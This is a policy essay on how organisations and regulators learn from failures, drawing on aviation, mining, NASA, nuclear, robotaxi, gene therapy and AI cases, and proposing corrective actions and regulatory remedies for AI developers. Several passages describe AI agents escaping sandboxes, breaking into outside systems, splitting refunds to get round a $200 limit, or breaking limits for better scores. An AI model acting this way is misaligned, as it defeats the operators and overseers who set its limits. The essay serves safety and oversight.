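Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes tended to have fewer accidents afterwards. One standard deviation more variety went with about 0.9 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes lead investigators to look beyond pilot error. An airline executive told them about two accidents in one year. A pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines of another, which lost their oil in flight. The airline eventually realised that both accidents had happened because staff were hurrying to depart on time.

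The benefit appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines and from better technology. The records can't show whether managers investigated more deeply or pilots learned from a wider range of mistakes.

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample included 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines, according to a release from Madsen's university, BYU. After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The risk then rose, returning to its old level about five years after the accident. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year.

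A typical mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years, so the 85% figure probably depends on a few second accidents. Madsen's data also could not show why the risk fell or why it rose again.

A fatal accident at one US mine reduced the risk at other mines by only 2.5% to 3%. But this small effect may save more lives, because it applies to many mines. If there were 1,000 other mines with the same initial risk, a 2.5% reduction at each of them would prevent about 29 times as many accidents as an 85% reduction at one.

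*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) tries to explain why the effect fades. It develops a theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tests it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of them had a serious error, such as having to withdraw an unsafe drug. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that these companies then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more on new clinical trials. Over time they became less cautious. No company in the sample focused equally well on safety and on other goals.

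This study measured what companies paid attention to, and more testing does not prove that their drugs became safer. Eight years is also a short time to watch companies learn, forget and learn again.

### Learning that appears in random data

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a flaw in a common way of measuring learning. Suppose a researcher predicts the result of each rocket launch from the organisation's counts of past successes and past failures. Between one failure and the next, only the count of successes rises. Each run of successes ends with a failure, which raises the failure count by one, and then a new run usually begins. The calculation therefore links failure to a high count of successes, and success to a high count of failures. The organisation seems to grow careless through success and to learn from failure, even if every result is random.

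To confirm this, the researchers generated random results in which no learning was possible, and the usual method still found learning. The method also found learning in real liver transplant records, but the apparent effect was about twice as large in random data with a similar death rate. A better test, which looked at whether a death affected the next few operations at the same hospital, found no clear learning in about 111,000 transplants. If anything, patients were more likely to die within a day if the previous patient had.

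The paper lists the launch and airline studies among those that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute them. The criticism may apply less to the airline study, which counted only events from the previous three years, an approach close to the remedy the paper recommends. The launch study's contrast between failure and success is more doubtful, since random data produce the same pattern.

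### How organisations lose a lesson

Some repairs deal only with the symptom. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the package store but left the agents with the same reasons to break out. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites a study of hospital nurses, which found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff dealt with every day.

Blame can end an inquiry too early, because once a company has dismissed somebody for a failure, its managers may assume that the problem has gone too. The same paper quotes Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who studies how organisations learn. When she asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame, they usually answered 2% to 5%, but they said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy.

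Other lessons never reach the people who need them. The Space Review describes how launch engineers responded to damaged wiring by inspecting existing boosters, testing insulation, and developing new procedures and special tools. The same kind of failure happened again 12 years later. According to the article, the industry is usually good at finding out what went wrong but has more trouble applying the knowledge elsewhere.

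Organisations also forget accidents when the people who remember them leave. Annual turnover in mining is 37%, according to BYU. If everyone were equally likely to leave, 40% of the people present at an accident would still be there after two years, and about 10% after five. This roughly matches the period over which the risk returned, though Madsen offers turnover only as a possible explanation. UT Austin also attributes forgetting to reorganisations, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error.

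At an AI developer, the system itself also changes. An engineer may fix a problem by adding an instruction for one model, and a colleague may remove the instruction a few months later because the next model doesn't seem to need it. Unless somebody wrote down why the instruction was added, the colleague won't know what to test before removing it.

### Challenger and Columbia

People in an organisation can also see a warning sign so often that they stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

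The shuttle's designers intended the O-rings that sealed its booster joints to suffer no damage from hot gas. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found such damage, studied it, concluded that the ring had enough material to spare, and accepted the risk. When damage appeared on later flights, each safe return seemed to support that decision. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

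Vaughan argued that the managers followed the normal procedures and did not knowingly break the rules to stay on schedule. Over the years, those procedures had come to treat the damage as acceptable, so reminding the managers to obey the rules would not have helped much.

NASA redesigned the joint, which never caused another accident, and created a new safety office. But Columbia broke up in February 2003 after foam insulation from its fuel tank hit its wing during launch. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam loss either. Yet it had happened on most flights that NASA had good pictures of, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

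In the October before the Columbia disaster, foam damaged one of Atlantis's boosters. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that there was little follow-up because the mission counted as a success. After the Columbia disaster, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

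The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. For example, the programmes that safety staff were supposed to check still funded them. NASA kept the lesson about the booster joint because it was built into the hardware, but gradually lost the lesson about how to treat warning signs, which depended on people continuing to act differently.

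Evaluation teams could repeat this pattern if agents probe their sandbox every week and nothing bad happens. Before a test begins, a developer can make this less likely by writing down which actions break a limit. If the team later wants to accept one of these actions as normal, somebody outside the team should have to approve the change and record the evidence for it. NASA also had a run without harm, so harmless tests alone should not count as enough evidence.

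### Writing a corrective action

A corrective action is a specific change that an organisation makes because of an investigation's findings. It needs a few parts to survive the pressures described above:

1. **An owner.** One named person has the authority and the budget to make the change.
2. **A deadline.** The owner also sets a temporary limit that applies until the work is finished.
3. **A test of effect.** Somebody decides in advance what result would show that the change works, and a person other than the owner runs the test.
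4. **A later re-check.** Somebody repeats the test after a set time, and whenever the model or its tools change.

The action stays open until the test succeeds, even if the owner finished the work weeks earlier. Otherwise a company can report that it completed every action without knowing whether any of them worked.

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $200, and a manager must approve anything larger. The agent finds that it can split a large refund into several small ones. Before anyone notices, it pays out $40,000 that the shop did not owe. The table compares two responses to this incident.

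| | Poor action | Good action |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Tell the agent to follow the refund policy, and remind staff to watch it | Apply the $200 limit to the total refunded on each order, in payment software that the agent cannot alter |
| Owner | "The support team" | The head of payments engineering |
| Deadline | "As soon as possible" | 14 March; until then, a manager approves every refund |
| Test of effect | None | Testers make 200 varied attempts to get around the limit; none succeeds, and ordinary refunds still go through |
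| Later re-check | None | Another team repeats the test on 14 September and before any change of model |

The poor action might work for a while, but nobody would know when it stopped working. It also relies on the agent to obey an instruction much like the one it had already bypassed.

The good action has limits too. If the attempts are independent, 200 straight failures make it unlikely that more than about 1.5% of such attempts would succeed. An agent that made thousands of attempts could still issue many improper refunds, so the shop should also compare its total refunds with the number of returned goods. The action also covers only refunds, so if the agent can issue discounts and gift cards, the investigators should ask whether it could split those.

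It makes sense to reserve the full procedure for serious incidents and near misses that could have become serious. Small faults need only a quick fix and a running count, so that somebody notices if they recur.

### How nuclear operators learned to share

The accident at Three Mile Island had a precursor at another plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered because they found the open valve in time and the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. In March 1979, those operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

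The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a peer review. The team includes experienced staff from other plants, who watch the work and interview people at every level. INPO also analyses events across the industry and tells its members what to change. Later review teams check whether each plant has made those changes.

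INPO gives each plant a score from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the scores from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. The scores also affect what plants pay for property insurance from the industry's mutual insurer.

Operators accepted all this partly because they believed another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this idea. Operators also wanted to avoid stricter government rules. Cooperating was easier because most of them were local monopolies at the time and lost few customers by helping one another.

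Pressure from other companies was sometimes not enough until the regulator acted. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

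INPO and the regulator both missed damage that had been growing for years at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. US plants became much safer overall in the decades after 1979, but regulators tightened their rules and operators gained experience in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

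### What AI developers share

The closest equivalent in AI is the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The next table compares what is publicly known about the two industries.

| | US nuclear operators | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator | Voluntary; the leading Chinese developers are outside the Forum |
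| Peer review | Regular visits to every plant | Occasional; in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results |
| Scores | Private scores that rival executives see | No shared private scores, though outside groups publish grades |
| Follow-up | Later teams check whether plants acted | No known joint check |
| Insurance | Scores affect premiums | No known link |

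The Forum's members may share more in private. But an agreement to exchange information is weaker than peer review, because a company can only share the problems it has noticed. Peer reviewers who visit a nuclear plant can find problems that the plant's own managers have come to accept.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had agents break into outside organisations' systems during tests. A visiting engineer from a rival might have asked each company how it knew its test agents were cut off from the internet. But AI companies compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did, and competition law could restrict what they discuss. Using reviewers from an independent body, or limiting reviews to containment and monitoring, would reduce both problems.

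In 2018, Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. He hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. McGregor (2026) concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this has not happened as he wanted, mainly because companies fear lawsuits. He recommends that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn those records into engineering requirements that don't add to the companies' legal risk.

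Requirements written after an incident would help the company that had it, but they would help other developers only if the company shared them. It could do so without telling the whole story. "Block test agents from submitting forms to live websites" is useful advice even if the reader doesn't know who learned it or how. But people who don't know the reason for a rule are more likely to drop it later.

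McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect and share information about software flaws. That would cover agents that break into other systems but leave out many other harms, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot.

### What public records reveal about responses

Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have marked reports that contain a response from the company responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents then in the database, along with 4,743 related reports. Only 48 incidents had a report marked this way. Most of the 163 marked reports quoted other people, such as victims and legislators, or recorded a company's answer to a journalist. Only five were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

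Microsoft said it intended to learn and improve after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. A company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre made a similar statement. Neither company said what it had learned or what it would do differently.

Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation both built and ran the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals when an AI system harms them.

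Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked at a much larger set of 9,705 entries from three databases. They used an AI model to pick out what people did after each incident, and found responses they could classify in 6,893 entries. They sorted these into 32 types, including investigations, the removal of a feature, lawsuits, compensation and denial. Between 37% and 42% of the labels in each database were for types missing from an earlier list of safety measures. Many of these were actions by courts and regulators, so companies were often not the only ones responding.

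Denial accounted for only 288 of about 24,000 labels, or 1.2%. Companies probably deny responsibility more often than this, because the model was instructed to look for steps that dealt with the harm.

Both studies depend on news coverage, which favours surprising and controversial events. The AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language reports, and a few people submitted hundreds of them. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, so they could miss a response that came a month later. They checked a sample of 375 extracted statements with a second AI model, which classified 87% as faithful to the article.

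News reports also rarely cover the work that matters most for learning. Engineers may retrain a model or change how they monitor it without telling anyone, so an incident with no public response may still have led to a good repair. Public responses may also have achieved nothing. One entry lists as an action YouTube's statement that thousands of people would be working around the clock to flag harmful videos, but Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies kept such promises or whether the measures worked.

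Regulators could get answers to those questions that no database built from news reports can provide. An agency that receives an incident report could write to the company six months later and ask what it changed, who tested the change and what the test showed. If the agency published short summaries of the answers, other developers could copy the repairs that had worked.

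## Keeping developers and regulators working after a serious failure

Six months after an incident, a regulator can ask a company what it has changed only if both are still operating. An organisation collapses when, after a failure, it can no longer operate or oversee others. It may run out of money, or lose its permission to operate, the staff who understand its systems, or the trust of the customers, owners and officials it depends on. One loss often leads to another. For example, a company without a licence earns nothing, so it lays off engineers, and the regulator then has less reason to believe that the company can fix the fault.

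### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), suffered all four losses. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

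KQED, a local broadcaster, reported that public opposition to driverless cars was already growing in the city and that there had been several other recent crashes. In August, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, days after the state let the company expand to round-the-clock service. At the time, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in California, could only suspend or revoke a permit. It instead agreed with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

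After the October crash, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told officials. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which draws on interviews with 88 people and more than 205,000 documents. By the morning after the crash, over 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Those who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

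| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| City police, fire and transport departments | The full video and, by employees' account, a full discussion of the dragging | Apparently nothing |
| Federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | A spoken summary, a video that did not play to the end, and a full copy later that day | The dragging, from the summary and from written reports one and ten days after the crash |
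| California DMV | A video, though investigators could not establish which version | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman | The impact and the dragging |

Staff showed the dragging to the police, which suggests they weren't trying to hide it from everyone. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the law firm found no intent to deceive and blamed failed leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" mentality. The law firm also found that Cruise was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver, according to Fortune (2024).

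But Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that GM was also the firm's client, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a more serious charge, filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

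The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, and the company soon stopped driverless rides in every city. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the chief executive and other senior managers left. Cruise also laid off so many people that the law firm could not interview some witnesses.

The federal fines were small compared with Cruise's losses. Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case, and NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The company had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019, Fortune (2023) reports. NHTSA also ordered a corrective action plan to improve Cruise's crash reporting, CarPro notes. About ten weeks after that order, in December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, which left little crash reporting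 for the plan to improve.

Quinn Emanuel called the DMV's suspension a "self-inflicted" wound, according to EV inFocus. This seems fair, because the DMV's complaint was largely about what Cruise had failed to disclose. GM's exit is harder to attribute to the crash, because GM cited growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the service. If Cruise had reported everything on the first day, it might have kept its permit and still lost its funding a few years later.

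### Why Waymo kept driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also had serious trouble with regulators but kept operating. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo restricted its own freeway driving and recalled the cars in June, before it had finished the software fix. The cars kept driving on city streets, and Waymo returned to the freeways later that year.

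On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the order did not apply. It filed two more recalls. According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they cover all 4,488 of its cars.

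| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One pedestrian seriously injured | No injuries in the freeway incidents |
| Disclosure | Left the dragging out of its first two written reports | Described the incidents in recall filings |
| DMV's powers | Suspend or revoke a permit | Also restrict roads, hours, fleet size and weather |
| DMV's order | No driverless cars anywhere in California | No driverless cars on California's freeways |
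| Owner's response | GM stopped funding it after 14 months | Alphabet kept it running |

Disclosure probably explains part of the difference. DMV officials had to trust what Waymo told them about its driving on city streets to leave it there. They had accused Cruise of withholding the most important fact. But Waymo had little chance to hide the November incidents, since police took part in one and a video of it spread widely.

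Other differences may have mattered as much. Waymo's cars had not hurt anyone in these incidents, and its overall safety record was good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* cites an independent study that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo also kept most of its income because the order did not affect its city rides. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of candour from those of luck, money and a regulator with more options.

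Waymo's survival also does not prove that it learned. The DMV cited "recurrent incursions" into work zones, which earlier corrections had not stopped, so Waymo apparently returned to the freeways too soon. The remedy for the closed-lane recall was still unfinished in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is also examining whether an update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

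### How gene therapy recovered

A failure can stall a whole field. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger a modified virus carrying a gene that his liver needed. He controlled his mild form of a rare disorder with drugs and diet, and had volunteered for a trial meant to help babies with the severe form. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later.

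The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had treated him even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. They had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. James Wilson, the director of the institute that ran the trial, had founded a company with an interest in the technology. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked other researchers about trials of similar viruses, it received 691 reports of serious adverse events. NIH rules required researchers to report these events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Many of the events may have come from the patients' illnesses, but NIH could not check this until researchers reported them.

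In January 2000, the FDA halted human trials at Wilson's institute while allowing trials elsewhere to continue. That March, the FDA and NIH announced that sponsors would have to submit monitoring plans for their trials, and that researchers would meet regularly to compare safety data. The government created an office to protect research volunteers, and the two agencies later built a shared database of adverse events. In a 2005 settlement, Wilson accepted limits on his work with human volunteers until 2010.

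Another setback followed in 2002, when two children in a French trial developed leukaemia. The treatment had inserted the new gene near one that can cause cancer. The FDA paused about 30 American trials that used the same kind of virus in blood stem cells, then let some resume for patients without good alternatives.

In 2017, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease. A gene therapy it approved in 2019 for a deadly muscle-wasting disease used a virus that Wilson's own laboratory had discovered. Better oversight and the discovery of safer viruses both contributed to this recovery. Regulators had stopped the dangerous work while allowing the research that might make it safe. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from running agents with internet access, while letting its researchers study the agents in isolation to learn why they had escaped.

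Some patients also died during the delay while waiting for treatments that might have come sooner. Nobody can say how many did, or how many others a faster return would have harmed.

### What the lawsuits did to Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it, alleging that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company cited operational problems as well as legal ones.

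The company's own account is more mixed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in a court application, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company said its legal costs had contributed, but that it could not have sustained the business even without them. It spent a lot to run the chatbots and earned little from them.

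Google hired both of the company's founders in August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit over a user's death, so the lawsuits also cannot be why they left.

The legal claims did cost the company money, and they probably deterred investors, who could not tell how much it might owe, so they may have hastened the bankruptcy, though the filings do not show by how much. A company in this position also has a reason to emphasise the cost of computing over the harm to its users. The case is weak evidence that liability destroys otherwise healthy AI companies.

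### When regulators fail

Regulators can fail by being abolished, being captured by the industry they oversee, or responding badly to an accident. Japan's nuclear regulators failed in all three ways around the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The country's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a commission set up by parliament concluded that the industry had captured the regulators. In September 2012, the government replaced the agency with a more independent one.

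Abolishing the old agency was a reasonable remedy because the new one took over its duties. By contrast, when the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025, it left their inquiry into the telephone hacks unfinished.

Japan also overcorrected after the Fukushima accident. As each surviving reactor stopped for routine inspection, national and local authorities withheld permission to restart it. Within 14 months of the accident, no reactors were running. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

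The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused about 1,280 extra deaths in large Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014. By their count, this was more than the accident had killed. The estimate leaves out any second accident that the shutdown prevented, and subsidies could have kept homes warm without restarting the reactors. Even so, the authorities seem to have paid much more attention to the danger of running reactors than of stopping them.

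A regulator may also write rules that fit only the last accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it might require safer package stores, but OpenAI's agents found another way out after the company had rebuilt its package store. A rule requiring outside testers to attack a sandbox by several routes would stay useful for longer. Emergency rules could also expire after a year unless the regulator renews them with evidence that they work. Companies would then lobby against renewal, so the evidence should be public.

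### Graded suspension

A regulator whose only penalty is a ban will hesitate to use it. As with pausing an evaluation, the regulator should act when the probability of harm times its size exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose, using invented figures, that the possible harm is $500 million and a full ban would cost everyone a total of $50 million. The regulator should then wait until the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If a limited restriction would prevent the same harm for $5 million, the regulator can act once the probability exceeds 1%.

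A ban can stop a company from testing long after it has fixed the fault, as happened to Pony.ai in California. In October 2021, one of its test cars hit a road divider after a rounding error switched off the driving system. The DMV withdrew the driverless permit at once. Pony.ai immediately corrected the code in the three affected cars, and NHTSA accepted the repair. But according to the California State Assembly briefing, the company could not test again until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver.

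Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to limit fleet size, location, speed and weather, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. A company can ask it to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. For an AI developer, a similar ladder might have four steps:

1. Staff must approve any action that a test agent takes outside its sandbox.
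2. Test agents lose all internet access, and the developer may run only a few at a time.
3. The developer stops training and testing the family of models involved.
4. It stops all training and testing of highly capable agents.

Each level of restriction needs a condition for restarting work, and the regulator should announce in advance what would move a developer to a stricter level. Otherwise a developer could repeat the same failure and receive the same mild restriction each time. Hiding an incident should move the developer up several levels at once.

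Graded suspension works less well when nobody knows where the fault lies. Self-driving cars that misread work zones are safer on roads without them, but an AI agent that breaks limits to get a better score may do so in any task. A ban on hacking tests could therefore leave the same behaviour in the company's coding tools. When the fault is unclear, the regulator should start with a stricter suspension and ease it as the developer learns more.

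### Insurance and reserves

Insurance can pay victims without bankrupting the company responsible. US nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of liability cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Compensation therefore does not depend on one company's survival, and each operator has a financial interest in the safety of the others.

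An AI insurer would have few past losses to base its prices on, and many of its customers could fail at once. Suppose it covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100 million loss. On average, it would pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is less than one in a million, so $1 billion is almost always enough. If all 100 use the same model and always fail together, the average stays the same, but each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $10 billion.

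Insurers could limit this risk by capping how much cover they sell to companies that use the same model. The largest losses would still need a shared fund like the nuclear one, or a government willing to pay.

Insured companies may also take less care. To discourage this, an insurer can make them pay the first part of any loss, charge more after repeated near misses, and refuse to cover an incident that managers concealed. It could also offer lower premiums to developers that let outsiders test their containment. But if insurers compete mainly on price, they may require few precautions.

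Reserves are simpler, because the company sets the money aside beforehand. US nuclear operators have to set aside money to dismantle their reactors, often in trusts that cannot be used for anything else. An AI developer could fund the safe shutdown of its models in the same way.

### Should the company survive?

Some organisations should close. If developers expect a rescue, they can take risks, keep the profits and leave others with the losses. The possibility of closure also gives their rivals a reason to be careful. Cruise's fate has presumably made other robotaxi companies more willing to tell regulators everything on the first day. A company has little claim to help if it hid an injury, repeated a failure it had promised to fix, or cannot compensate its victims.

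This objection is strongest for the largest developers. OpenAI kept operating after the Hugging Face break-in. As more hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on a developer, officials will find it harder to stop its work. A regulator loses much of its power over a company once the company's failure would do too much harm to allow.

Closing an organisation after a failure has dangers too. Managers who fear closure have a reason to conceal failures, a problem that safe harbours are meant to reduce. Closure can also scatter the people who know what went wrong, as Cruise's layoffs did. A bankrupt AI developer may leave models running after it can no longer pay anyone to monitor them.

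Governments can avoid most of this conflict by protecting a company's safety functions without protecting its owners. Britain did something similar with Railtrack, the private company that owned its railway tracks. In October 2000, a train derailed on a badly cracked rail at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack imposed hundreds of emergency speed limits and faced huge repair bills, while the cost of a separate upgrade rose uncontrollably. A year later, at the government's request, a court put the company into a special form of administration designed to keep the railway operating. Trains kept running, and a not-for-profit company took over the tracks in 2002.

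### A continuity plan for an AI developer

A continuity plan names the functions that must go on if a developer fails, and who will perform them. It might cover at least these four:

| Function | Danger if it stops | Arrangement made in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and shutdown | Agents keep acting with nobody watching | An outside team with working access to stop them |
| Incident records | Investigators and victims lose evidence | Copies held by an independent custodian |
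| Security of the model's weights | A thief or an unsuitable buyer gets the model | Prepaid secure storage, and a regulator's approval before any sale |
| Contact with outsiders | Victims cannot report harm or get answers | A phone line that the custodian staffs |

The plan needs dedicated funding, because a failing company pays its most urgent bills first. Suppose the functions require 40 people at an average of $500,000 a year, and $2 million a month in computing. Six months would cost $22 million. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a start-up would struggle to. A regulator could therefore limit this requirement to developers whose models would be dangerous without supervision.

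It also needs legal force, because bankruptcy courts put creditors first. Character.AI said it had filed "to engage in value-maximizing transactions", and the highest bidder for a model may not be the safest owner. Under US law, though, when a hospital goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints an ombudsman to monitor patients' care. Legislators could create a similar post for advanced AI models, with the power to object to a sale and to ask the court to keep a model offline.

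Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so the custodian should hold the incident records and the means to shut the model down, but take the weights only if the company can no longer protect them. At least once a year, the outside team should practise running the monitors and stopping a real model without help from the developer's staff, so that it can find and fix problems such as expired passwords before a bankruptcy.

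No plan of this kind can cover a model whose weights the developer has published.

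## Learning about disasters that have not happened

Developers and regulators have to learn from events that stopped short of an unrecoverable failure, because they cannot wait for one to happen and then investigate it. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for organisations that have very few events to study. An organisation can examine each rare event in much more detail, recording many aspects of it and collecting several interpretations. It can also treat near misses and imagined events as additional experience.

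Interpreting a near miss is the difficult part. March and colleagues point out that when a pilot swerves just in time to avoid another plane, the event supports both the conclusion that collisions are a real danger and the conclusion that the airline's pilots know how to avoid them. The connections that OpenAI's rebuilt package store rejected on 6 July were ambiguous in the same way.

### Scoring a near disaster

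The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduces this ambiguity by calculating how close an event came to disaster. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has scored events at American reactors by the chance that they would have led to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break down. The method has four main steps.

1. A plant's operator reports an event, such as a power failure or a broken pump.
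2. NRC staff screen out the reports that clearly involved little risk.
3. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of that plant, which covers the equipment and human actions that could prevent core damage and how likely each is to fail.
4. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed, then calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too.

If staff find broken equipment but no emergency has occurred, the analysts calculate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an official description of the method, gives these thresholds:

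| Chance of core damage | Label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Significant precursor |

On 24 July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically, and its emergency diesel generators and backup water pumps started. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down and has to be cooled, so core damage would have required further failures in its cooling systems. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the event a score of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000.

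Scores help regulators decide which events deserve the most attention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Both began with a loss of outside power. A regulator that only counted precursors would have treated those two like the others. The NRC's most serious category includes a set of faults found at Davis-Besse in 2002, the year workers discovered the corroded reactor lid.

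The labels can still mislead. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the South Texas event, but the NRC did not count it as a precursor because the agency uses a higher threshold at some plants for events that disrupt a running reactor. Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

### Could anyone score AI incidents this way?

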